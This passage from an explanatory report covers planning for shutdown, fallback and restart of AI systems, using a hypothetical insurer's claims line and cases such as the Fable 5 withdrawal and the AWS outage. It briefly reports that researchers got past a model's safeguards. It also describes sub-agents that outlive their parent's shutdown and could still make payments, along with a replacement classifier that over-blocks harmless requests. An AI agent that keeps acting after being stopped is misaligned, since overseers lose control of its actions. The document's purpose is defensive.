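Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company gives no figures for the delays or the number of cars that stalled.

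Stopping to request help when it can't resolve a situation is cautious behavior for a single car, and Waymo says the rule had worked in smaller outages. The rule causes problems when one event triggers requests from the whole fleet. Suppose 500 cars each request help once a day, and each request takes a minute to handle. One person can easily handle the resulting 21 or so requests an hour. If a power cut makes every car request help once an hour, the company immediately needs nine people to handle 500 requests an hour.

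Stalled robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

Waymo eventually paused its service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The cars were in a safe state when parked at the kerb, but not when waiting in the road. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. If the cars then send staff fewer confirmation requests, staff will have less work, but they will also check fewer of the cars' decisions in unusual conditions.

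### A safe state for the whole claims line

For each part that could be off, the insurer needs to decide what the others should do:

| Part that is off | What the rest of the line does |
|---|---|
| Reader | The insurer stores new claims unread, and the Payer finishes those that already have facts and a fraud rating |
| Fraud Scorer | The Payer treats a missing rating as missing, pays only very small claims and leaves the others waiting |
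| Payer | The Reader and Fraud Scorer continue, so that claims are ready when payments resume |
| Monitor | The Payer makes only as many payments as staff can check, about 1,000 a day |
| Hosted model | The Reader, Payer and Monitor stop, the insurer stores new claims, and staff take the most urgent |

When the Monitor is off, the Payer may need to slow down even if it is working correctly, because the insurer can no longer tell if that changes.

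The limit for very small claims should be low, with a cap on the total paid each day, because dishonest customers will adapt to the limit.

### What the staff can carry

Under these rules, the staff are the fallback for the worst case, when the hosted model is down. If *a* claims arrive each day and the fallback can process *c*, the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *c*)*t*. With 10,000 claims arriving and staff processing 1,200, the backlog grows by 8,800 a day and reaches 26,400 after three days. A customer who joined the queue then would wait 22 days if the line stayed off and the staff worked in order of arrival.

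Hiring more people would barely help. Doubling the staff would still leave a backlog of 22,800 after three days, and keeping up would take more than eight times the current number. The insurer therefore has to choose whom the staff serve first, and it needs a way to identify those people without the Reader. A box on the claim form for customers to tick if they have nowhere to live tonight would be enough.

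The figure of 1,200 may also be out of date. Staff who see only the claims that the Payer refers to them get little practice at ordinary ones, and new employees may never have handled a claim from start to finish. The people who wrote the manual procedure may have left. If the rate had fallen by a quarter, to 900 a day, the backlog after three days would be 27,300, only 900 more than at the old rate. But 300 fewer urgent customers would get help each day, and tired, unpractised staff might make more mistakes on the claims they did handle.

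The insurer can find out by having the staff process real claims by hand for a full day every few months and counting the claims and the errors. This also keeps the staff in practice. A full day is a better test than an hour because people can work faster for an hour than they can all day.

### A second supplier

The other obvious fallback is a hosted model from a different company. Counts by Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, seem to show a growing need for one. Ookla recorded a combined 6 days of serious disruption for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

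These counts can't be used to compare suppliers' reliability or to estimate how many hours each service was down. Ookla counted a day for a service when American users filed more than ten times that service's median number of daily reports between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, so its median was low, and growth in its number of users could push later days over the threshold. ChatGPT had four of the five largest disruptions to an AI service in the data, but few of its days counted because its median was high.

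The value of a second supplier depends mainly on whether the two fail together. Suppose each is down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If the second is also down for a tenth of the first's downtime, both are down for nearly nine hours a year.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Several leading AI services had trouble on the same morning in September 2026. The times in the table come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Those for Gemini come from Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

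| Service | Time of trouble (Pacific time) | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 to about 10:00 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7:43 to 8:17, then a second episode | A routing error, for the first episode |
| Gemini (Google) | About 7:45 to 8:15, from user reports | None |

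ITPro reports that OpenAI's trouble ended at 9:15, while Engadget and Monitor give 9:55. Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates, so some requests still got through.

#### Was there a common cause?

Claude and Grok are the most likely to have shared a cause. Their problems began within minutes of each other, and Anthropic had announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the outage but did not name them, and Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related.

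However, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after having trouble connecting it to its other data centres, so Grok may have been running in a different building. One fault could still have affected both buildings, for instance through a shared power supply, but nobody has publicly confirmed that.

The link to ChatGPT is weaker. ITPro reports speculation that people shut out of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's, so this is possible, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. The three largest cloud companies reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally.

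Gemini may hardly have failed. Google never confirmed a full outage, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The user reports fall almost exactly within the period of OpenAI's routing error, so some may have come from people who had just switched from ChatGPT or who blamed the wrong service. Google did acknowledge a problem with newly created access keys, which would have affected anyone who tried to set up Gemini as an emergency backup that morning, but not necessarily customers who already had a key.

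#### What a backup would have been worth

If the insurer had used Claude with Grok as its backup, both would have had problems at the same time for 2 hours and 46 minutes. That is over three times the 53 minutes a year that two independent suppliers would be expected to be down together if each were down 1 per cent of the time. ChatGPT would have covered the first 80 minutes before it also developed problems. Gemini would probably have been the best backup if the insurer already had a working key, though nobody could have known beforehand which backup would be best.

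Having several suppliers also helps little unless work moves between them. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, had an incident lasting 2 hours and 14 minutes that day. In status updates preserved in Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026), Cursor attributed errors in requests to Claude models to a problem at Anthropic. An insurer that wants automatic switching has to build it. It also has to test the second model on its own claims, because the Fraud Scorer learned from the first model's output.

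For an outage this short, the insurer might do better to wait. If claims arrive evenly around the clock, about 1,200 would have come in during Claude's outage, which is one day's work for the staff. Switching to a less familiar model for three hours could cause errors that do more harm than the delay.

A second supplier is much more useful when the first becomes unavailable for an unknown period, as Anthropic's two models did on 12 June 2026. A government order against one company leaves its competitors running, even if they rent space in the same building. To protect against technical failures, the insurer should ask both suppliers which data centres they use and whether either can run without the ones they share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge the risk of a repeat when suppliers don't explain overlapping failures. If the suppliers won't answer,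 the insurer should assume that both could be down at once and plan for staff to work without them.

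## Carry out the shutdown and the restart

A good safe state and a ready fallback do little good if the owner carries out the shutdown steps in the wrong order. Suppose the insurer pauses the Payer over a three-day holiday weekend to correct its payment rules. Claims keep arriving, the Reader and the Fraud Scorer keep preparing them, and the staff pay the most urgent ones by hand.

### The order of a planned stop

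1. Warn the dependents. The insurer tells the bank, the staff and the teams that use the payment figures when the Payer will stop, what they will receive in the meantime, and when it should return. This comes first because some of them may need days to prepare.
2. Start the fallback while the Payer still works. If the staff find that they can't open the claims or instruct the bank, the insurer can postpone the stop. During the overlap, each claim must go either to the Payer or to the staff, or some customers will get paid twice.
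3. Refuse new work. The Payer stops taking claims from the queue. If it kept taking them, it would never run out of work in hand.
4. Finish or cancel the work in hand. The insurer sets a deadline and gives whatever remains to a person, with a record of how far each payment got.
5. Disable schedules and anything that the Payer's silence would trigger. A timer may start the Payer every night, and another program may restart it whenever it stops responding. If either is still active when the Payer stops, the Payer may come back on without anyone noticing.
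6. Stop the Payer and revoke its access. The bank should now reject any instruction that carries the Payer's key. Payments in progress need that key, so the insurer can't revoke it sooner without breaking them.
7. Confirm that nothing still runs.

The warning has to go through a channel that will still work during the shutdown. Gergely's article *What caused the large AWS outage?*, in the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reports that some companies could not update their status pages during the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Those pages ran on a product that depended on AWS.

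Step 5 removes risks, but it also turns off protections the insurer normally needs. One program restarts the Payer when it crashes, and an alarm sounds when payments stop. The insurer should therefore write down everything it disables and who will turn it back on.

Revoking access also protects against mistakes in the earlier steps, since a forgotten copy of the Payer can't pay anyone without a key. The Payer needs its own key, because revoking one that the staff also use would disable the fallback.

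For the final check, the insurer should rely on the bank's records more than its own control panel, which may show only that somebody pressed the button. Any payment instruction that reached the bank after the stop must have come from something still running. Someone who did not carry out the shutdown should do the check and repeat it after the hour when nightly jobs usually start.

### What an emergency cuts

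If the Payer has begun sending money to thieves, the insurer can't spend a day preparing. It should revoke the Payer's access first, because the bank can block a key even if the Payer no longer responds to commands. The rest of the order changes too:

| Step | In an emergency | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warn dependents | Another person does it during the stop, or afterwards | Dependents learn of the stop from errors, or act on missing data |
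| Start the fallback | After the stop | About 420 claims an hour arrive with nobody to pay them |
| Refuse new work | The Payer stops without sending a proper refusal | Other programs keep resending their requests |
| Finish work in hand | Cut | Staff must trace every half-finished payment |
| Disable schedules and triggers | Straight after revoking access | The Payer may restart in the meantime, though without its key |
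| Confirm that nothing runs | Never cut | |

If the stop interrupts 100 payments and a member of staff needs ten minutes to check each one with the bank, tracing them all takes almost 17 hours. That work is worth doing to stop a theft, but probably not to correct a spelling mistake in the Payer's letters.

When a supplier fails, the insurer has no say in the first four steps, but it should still carry out the others. If it leaves the Payer switched on while the hosted model is down, the Payer will resume as soon as the model returns, perhaps overnight, with a full queue and nobody watching.

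### Orphaned tasks

AI agents make the last three steps harder, because an agent can start work that nobody listed beforehand. Suppose the Payer needs a photograph of a damaged car. It starts a second agent, a sub-agent, to ask the customer for one, and the sub-agent schedules a reminder for each of the next five days. Switching off the Payer stops neither the sub-agent nor the reminders. When the customer sends the photograph, no program is left to use it. If the sub-agent also has permission to pay small claims, it could still send money after the Payer is switched off.

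One remedy is a stop signal that passes down the chain. Each agent keeps a list of the sub-agents, programs and timers it has started. When it receives the signal, it forwards it to everything on the list and waits for confirmation before stopping, because a stopped agent can't forward anything. A crashed agent can't forward the signal either, and its list may be lost in the crash. The records are therefore safer outside the agent, where it also can't change them.

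Limited lifespans stop sub-agents even if a signal gets lost. The insurer could give every sub-agent 15 minutes, after which the surrounding software ends it unless the Payer has renewed its time. Stopping by default is usually safer. But a short lifespan can end useful work if renewals fail briefly, while a long one lets orphaned tasks keep running.

Resource caps limit the damage if both of these fail. A cap might cover the number of payments, the money spent on model calls, or the number of agents that an agent may start. Sub-agents have to share their parent's allowance. If each agent instead had its own allowance of 20 payments and three sub-agents, an agent, its three sub-agents and their nine sub-agents could make 260 payments between them without any agent exceeding its cap.

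How well these remedies work depends on who controls the agents. In the simplest arrangement that Reid and colleagues describe, one organisation governs every agent. It can build a single control that stops everything, as OpenAI has done for its training jobs. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none can stop the others' agents on its own, so the agreement has to require each of them to obey a stop signal. On the open internet there may be no such agreement. An owner can revoke the access it granted and refuse further messages, but any work its agent handed to a stranger's agent may continue.

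### What a stop cannot undo

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, makes the general point that stopping an agent may leave its work running and may not undo its effects on outside systems. A customer who received a refusal may already have sold the damaged car, and another company may have copied the wrong figures into its accounts.

The amount of harm that a shutdown cannot undo depends on how long the fault went unnoticed. In the earlier example of linked mistakes, the Reader and the Monitor let through 120 bad payments a day. If the insurer discovers this after ten days and stops the line at once, 1,200 bad payments will already have gone out.

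About 100,000 claims would have passed through the line in those ten days, and recalling every payment would take money from customers who were owed it. The insurer has to identify the bad payments, ask each recipient or bank to return the money, and accept that some will refuse. Briefly delaying an action that the insurer can't reverse is more useful than stopping the system quickly afterwards. If the Payer held large payments for an hour before instructing the bank, the insurer could cancel those still waiting.

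### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers went through a shutdown with almost none of the preparatory steps. The company had released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was generally available, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

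On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

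#### How long Anthropic had

According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down in a call at 1 pm Eastern time, citing a threat to national security that it did not explain. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

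NDTV, an Indian news channel, reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes after receiving the directive and that the models disappeared within that time. But according to the times in Axios, access ended more than four and a half hours after the order. In either case, Anthropic's customers had no useful warning.

#### Why everyone lost access

The order used export controls to bar only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, notes that the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off American customers too.

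The same could happen to any owner who has to stop serving one group. An insurer ordered to stop automatic payments in one country will have to stop them everywhere if the Payer has no record of where each customer lives. Recording the country on each claim and rehearsing a partial stop would prevent that. Checking nationality would be much harder, since it would require collecting sensitive documents from every user.

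Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It had seen a narrow technique that exposed a few software flaws, and later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set.

#### What customers lost and what they kept

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable across Copilot, its programming assistant, but still offered Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Many customers could therefore fall back that evening on a weaker model from the same company, if their software let them choose it.

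The most detailed account of a customer's evening comes from O'Reilly, a technology publisher. Gene Kim, who writes about software operations, had begun a ten-day plan to prove that his project could continue without Fable. Fable was to write the missing documentation and the answers to a set of tests. A fresh session of Opus would then attempt the tests using only the project's files. Kim was about a day into the plan when the order came. The two parts of the project that relied on Fable's judgement fell back to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation. Kim declared an incident of the highest severity, took central control of the work and stopped five timers.

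Kim was right to try a removal test, but the order came before he could finish it. The switch in mid-conversation also shows a drawback of automatic fallbacks, since one model has to continue from another's half-finished reasoning. For an insurer, it may be safer to return a half-examined claim to the queue and let the second model examine it from the beginning.

There is little evidence of wider harm. The heads of several Indian technology companies told NDTV about the disruption, and one, Ashish Tandon of Indusface, called it "an operational shock". But they spoke mostly in general terms and gave no figures for lost work or money. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would probably have done far more damage.

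#### The return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Customers who bought Fable through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited a little longer than those who bought it directly from Anthropic.

Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocked a request, users received a notice and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Within days, some users complained of restricted coding and blocked questions about basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Customers who had tested Fable in June needed to test it again in July, even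 though the name was the same.

Another such withdrawal is possible, and Anthropic warned investors of the risk in its share prospectus, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Why a restart can fail

A restart is dangerous even if nothing about the system has changed. The restarted system may have a full queue, out-of-date records and many programs that have been trying to reach it. Sometimes it stays overloaded long after the original fault has gone. Bronson and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and called it metastable failure.

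Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A program that gets no answer within ten seconds tries twice more, at ten-second intervals, and then gives up. At that load, every program gets an answer on its first try.

Now the server stops for a minute. After 20 seconds, it is receiving 80 new requests a second, 80 second attempts and 80 third attempts, or 240 in all. By the end of the minute, 12,000 requests are waiting, which is two minutes' work. When the server comes back, it starts with the oldest request, but the program that sent it has already stopped waiting, so the answer is useless. The same is true of every request behind it. Because no answer arrives in time, the programs keep retrying, and 240 requests a second continue to arrive.

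The server will not recover by itself, even though it now has no faults, it is running at full speed, and no more people than usual need it. The one-minute stop triggered the failure, and the repeated requests now sustain it.

Emptying the queue is not always enough either. The programs still trying would send 240 requests a second for the next ten seconds, leaving 1,400 in the queue. The server would need 14 seconds to process those, so requests would again wait longer than ten seconds and the failure would resume. Engineers have to empty the queue while turning away some of the new requests, then let more through as the server catches up.

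It is better to prevent the loop. Programs can wait longer after each failed attempt, and add a random delay so that they don't all retry at once. The server can discard requests that have waited too long. More spare capacity helps too, but in this example the server would need to handle 240 requests a second, three times its normal load.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS had a failure of this kind in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes an outage that lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 pm the next day. Engineers had repaired the original fault by 2:25 am, but the outage continued for nearly 12 more hours.

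#### How the address disappeared

DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many of AWS's other services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet system that turns a name into the numerical addresses of particular machines. AWS updates these addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that updates can continue if one fails.

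On that night, two of the Enactors came into conflict:

1. One Enactor was running unusually slowly. At the start, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that check was soon out of date.
2. Another Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its own old one.
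4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every numerical address for the database.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. Having several Enactors protected AWS if one failed, but also made the conflict possible. Gergely complains that AWS never explained why the first Enactor was so slow, or why the clean-up removed all the addresses.

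#### What went wrong after the repair

The hardest problem to fix was in EC2, AWS's service for renting out computing power as virtual machines. A management program keeps a "lease" on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the outage. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

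When the database came back at 2:25 am, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 am they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines that ran the management program, which emptied those machines' queues. By 5:28 am, three hours after the database had recovered, every server had a lease again.

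This was a metastable failure, because the repeated attempts kept the overload going after the trigger had gone. It also shows a drawback of limited lifespans, since leases that normally expire one at a time can all need renewal together after a long stop.

Later problems followed from the recovery itself:

| Pacific time, 20 October | What was still failing | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:28 to 10:36 am | New virtual machines started, but a backlog of network settings left them without connections | Reduced the load on the program that distributes the settings |
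| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Automatic health checks judged working equipment to be faulty and removed it from service | Switched off automatic removal at 9:36 am, which ended the connection errors, and restored it at 2:09 pm |
| 11:23 am to 1:50 pm | Limits on requests to EC2 were still in force | Relaxed them gradually |

The health checks failed because they were testing new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so equipment kept leaving and rejoining the service. This added load to the checks, which slowed down and caused still more capacity to be removed. As with the Spanish power plants, a protective measure took equipment out of service just when the system needed it.

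Some customers of Redshift, a service for analysing data, had to wait even longer. When a Redshift machine fails to renew its credentials, automation arranges a replacement. During the outage the credentials expired, but EC2 could not supply new machines, so the replacements got stuck. AWS did not finish restoring these customers' systems until 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended. A person could have seen that the machines needed only new credentials and did not have to be replaced.

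AWS's support centre failed in another way. It moved to a different region as planned, but a program that supplied account details began returning invalid answers, which blocked legitimate customers. Engineers had prepared for the program to give no answer, but not for it to give an invalid one.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict. It also promised to test lease recovery at scale and to limit incoming work according to queue length. Other owners can copy that test, because restarting a system that has been off for five minutes, with an empty queue, gives little idea of how it will behave after three hours off.

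### Restart the line and clear the backlog

The insurer should begin its own restart by resolving the payments that the stop interrupted. The Payer's records may show a payment as unsent when the bank has already made it, and a restarted Payer would then send it again. Comparing the Payer's records with the bank's will find most of these cases. If every payment also carries a unique reference, the bank can reject a second instruction with the same reference.

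Next, the insurer checks the corrected rules on a few hundred claims and starts the Monitor. It gives the Payer its key back only after both steps. If the Payer restarted before the Monitor, it would work through its largest queue with no check. Once the Payer is stable, the insurer restores the schedules and alarms from step 5, using the list it made when it disabled them.

After the three-day stop, 26,400 claims are waiting. Suppose the line can process 12,000 claims a day when it runs at full capacity. New claims take up 10,000 of those, which leaves 2,000 a day for the backlog. If *B* is the backlog, *k* the line's daily capacity and *a* the number of new claims a day, the time to clear it is *B*/(*k* − *a*), or

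26,400 ÷ 2,000 = 13.2 days.

The backlog from each day of stoppage therefore takes 4.4 days to clear. With spare capacity of only 1,000 claims a day, it would take more than 26 days, and with no spare capacity the backlog would never shrink.

If the line works in order of arrival, a claim that comes in at the moment of restart has 26,400 others ahead of it and waits 2.2 days, not 13. The wait then shortens until the backlog is gone. The insurer can still put urgent claims first, as the staff did during the stop. If urgent claims are few, this will add little delay for everyone else.

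The backlog may also contain duplicate claims, because customers who hear nothing tend to apply again. If a tenth of those waiting did so, the line would need another 1.3 days to process the 2,640 extra claims, and it might pay some customers twice unless it detected the duplicates.

Starting slowly can make sense, even though it prolongs the delay. At full capacity, the Payer would send the bank up to a fifth more payments than usual, which might set off the bank's fraud controls, and an error in the new rules would affect 12,000 claims on the first day. If the insurer processes only 5,000 claims that day, the backlog grows to 31,400 and the whole recovery takes 16.7 days. The extra three and a half days seem justified after a change to the payment rules, but probably not after a brief interruption in which nothing changed.

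The insurer should also consider how long the backlog will take to clear when deciding how long to wait for a supplier. An insurer that relied on Fable alone and waited out the 18 days in June would have had 158,400 claims in the queue when the model returned. At 2,000 a day, clearing them would have taken until the middle of September.

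## Check that the replacement does what others relied on

A specification for a replacement normally lists what the system is supposed to do. The people and systems that depend on it have adapted to what it actually does, including its faults. Suppose the insurer replaces the Reader with a more accurate one that meets the same specification. Four kinds of difference could still cause trouble:

| What changes | How someone may have come to rely on it |
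|---|---|
| Errors | Staff look twice at handwritten sevens because the old Reader often misread them, but the new Reader misreads something else |
| Format | The Payer accepts an amount written as 1200.00 and rejects 1,200 |
| Speed | The Payer waits ten seconds for the facts and then refers the claim to staff, but the new Reader takes twelve |
| Refusals | The old Reader marked illegible claims as unreadable, so staff read them, but the new Reader guesses |

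### Fewer errors, but new ones

Suppose the old Reader gets 98.0 per cent of claims right and the new one gets 98.5 per cent right. The gain of half a point is a net figure. The new Reader fixes 1.2 per cent of claims and breaks 0.7 per cent, which gives these daily numbers:

| | New Reader right | New Reader wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Reader right | 9,730 | 70 | 9,800 |
| Old Reader wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
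| Total | 9,850 | 150 | 10,000 |

Errors fall from 200 to 150 a day, but the replacement gets 70 claims a day wrong that the old Reader handled correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call such errors negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases, here 70 of 10,000 claims, or 0.7 per cent.

Nobody can work out this rate from the two accuracy figures. The new Reader would be 98.5 per cent accurate whether it had fixed 50 of the old errors and made no new ones, or fixed all 200 and made 150 new ones.

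Two equally accurate systems can fail on different cases. Yan and colleagues describe two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random starting values used in training. Both classified 78.3 per cent of the images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of them. If each copy was right on half of those, switching from one to the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of all the images without improving accuracy.

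New errors can do more harm than old ones because nobody is prepared for them. Suppose the old Reader makes 200 errors a day, and engineers have tuned the Monitor until it misses only 5 per cent of them, so the insurer makes 10 bad payments a day. The new Reader makes 150 errors a day, of which 80 are of the old kind and 70 are new. If the Monitor still misses 5 per cent of the old kind but misses 60 per cent of the new kind, the insurer makes 46 bad payments a day, more than four times as many as before.

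The Fraud Scorer has adapted to the old Reader too. Suppose the old Reader usually merged the lines of a repair bill into one. The insurer's accuracy test checks only the total, so it never counted this as an error. The old Reader kept the lines separate only on neatly printed bills, and many of those were forgeries. The Fraud Scorer therefore learned to treat many lines on a bill as a sign of fraud.

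The new Reader records every line of every bill, so another 200 honest customers a day get a high fraud rating. The Payer now refers 500 claims a day to staff because of their fraud ratings, up from 300. Those referrals take up 42 per cent of the staff's daily capacity of 1,200 claims, instead of 25 per cent. If another part of the line stops, the staff can take on 200 fewer claims a day than the shutdown plan assumes. A test of the Reader alone would not reveal the extra high fraud ratings or their effect on the staff's capacity.

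### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining the Fraud Scorer on the new Reader's output may work, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining is not always enough. They call an improvement to one model self-defeating if it makes a dependent model worse, even after engineers have retrained the dependent model.

Their main experiment used the kind of system that might help a car drive itself. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the shift can be used to calculate distance. Two other models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians.

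Wu and colleagues replaced a first model trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in the shift itself. On the test they had chosen for that model, the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors, but the score of one car detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100, and the score of the pedestrian detector of the same design fell from 34.4 to 27.6.

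The two detectors seem to have got worse for different reasons. The new first model was better at nearby objects and worse at distant ones, and most cars in the images were fairly far away. The first model's test therefore rewarded accuracy that the car detector did not need.

That can't explain the pedestrian result, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the first model had improved. But the detector also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the new first model raised the detector's score from 30.5 to 34.2.

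They also identify other causes. The dependent model may be too simple to use better input, or it may have too few examples to learn from it. The insurer could have the second problem, since itemised bills contain more detail than merged ones and it has a limited number of confirmed frauds to train on. A dependent model may also combine two sources whose errors cancel out, so correcting only one makes the combined result less accurate.

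Wu and colleagues studied one experimental system with much smaller models than today's, and they accept that improving a model often helps the models that depend on it. The insurer can't use their result to estimate how likely a self-defeating improvement is, but the result is a good reason to test the Fraud Scorer again after retraining it.

### Regressions in newer language models

More recent experiments have found many regressions when a newer language model replaces an older one. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model name in the request. The questions covered specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following exact instructions. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points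 and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change of model | Questions | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
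| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, performance on some questions got reliably worse, even when the average rose. Xu and Wu checked their method by randomly shuffling the answers between the two models 1,000 times. In at least 950 of those trials, the method detected no changed questions.

Format differences account for nearly all of the last fall in the table. The score for following instructions dropped by 3.9 points when the checking program required the exact format, but by only 0.04 points when it allowed small differences. A person reading the answers would hardly have noticed the change, but a program like the Payer, which rejects anything in the wrong format, would have failed more often.

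These rates are probably higher than the insurer would see. Xu and Wu chose sets of questions that the models sometimes got wrong, because a question that every model always answers correctly can't reveal a change. They also tested only one company's models.

The effect of an upgrade also depends on how the customer uses the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how well passages answered search queries and compared their grades with people's. They measured the negative flip rate, the share of judgements that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, this rate was 28.0 per cent under one set of instructions. Under a second, more structured set, it was 11.5 per cent and the average score improved. For a minor update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash,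 the rate was only 2.3 per cent under the first set.

Anyone quoting such a rate should say what it is a share of. Yu and colleagues describe the 28 per cent as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but their results rule this out. The older model got 56 to 60 per cent of judgements right, so losing 28 per cent of those would have lowered the score by at most 17 points, and it fell by more than 20. The figure must be a share of all judgements, so the newer model got wrong nearly half of the judgements that the older one got right.

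### Instructions written for the old model

Customers instruct a language model through a written prompt, which engineers may spend months refining for one model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PromptBridge* that such a prompt often performs worse on another model than the best prompt for that model. A prompt refined for GPT-4o scored 92.27 per cent on a programming test when they used it with OpenAI's o3, while the best prompt for o3 scored 98.37. The best prompt for GPT-5 scored 68.70 per cent with a Llama model that could reach 79.47.

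Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the new model's performance with the borrowed prompt and its performance with its own best prompt. That gap shows how much a customer could gain by rewriting the instructions, but not whether service would get worse than it was with the old model.

Other work suggests that most instructions carry over fairly well from one model to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that using a prompt tuned for one of 11 models on another lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 per cent compared with the second model's ordinary prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that prompts whose worked examples had been cut to the minimum usually still worked on other models. Prompts with longer examples transferred more reliably.

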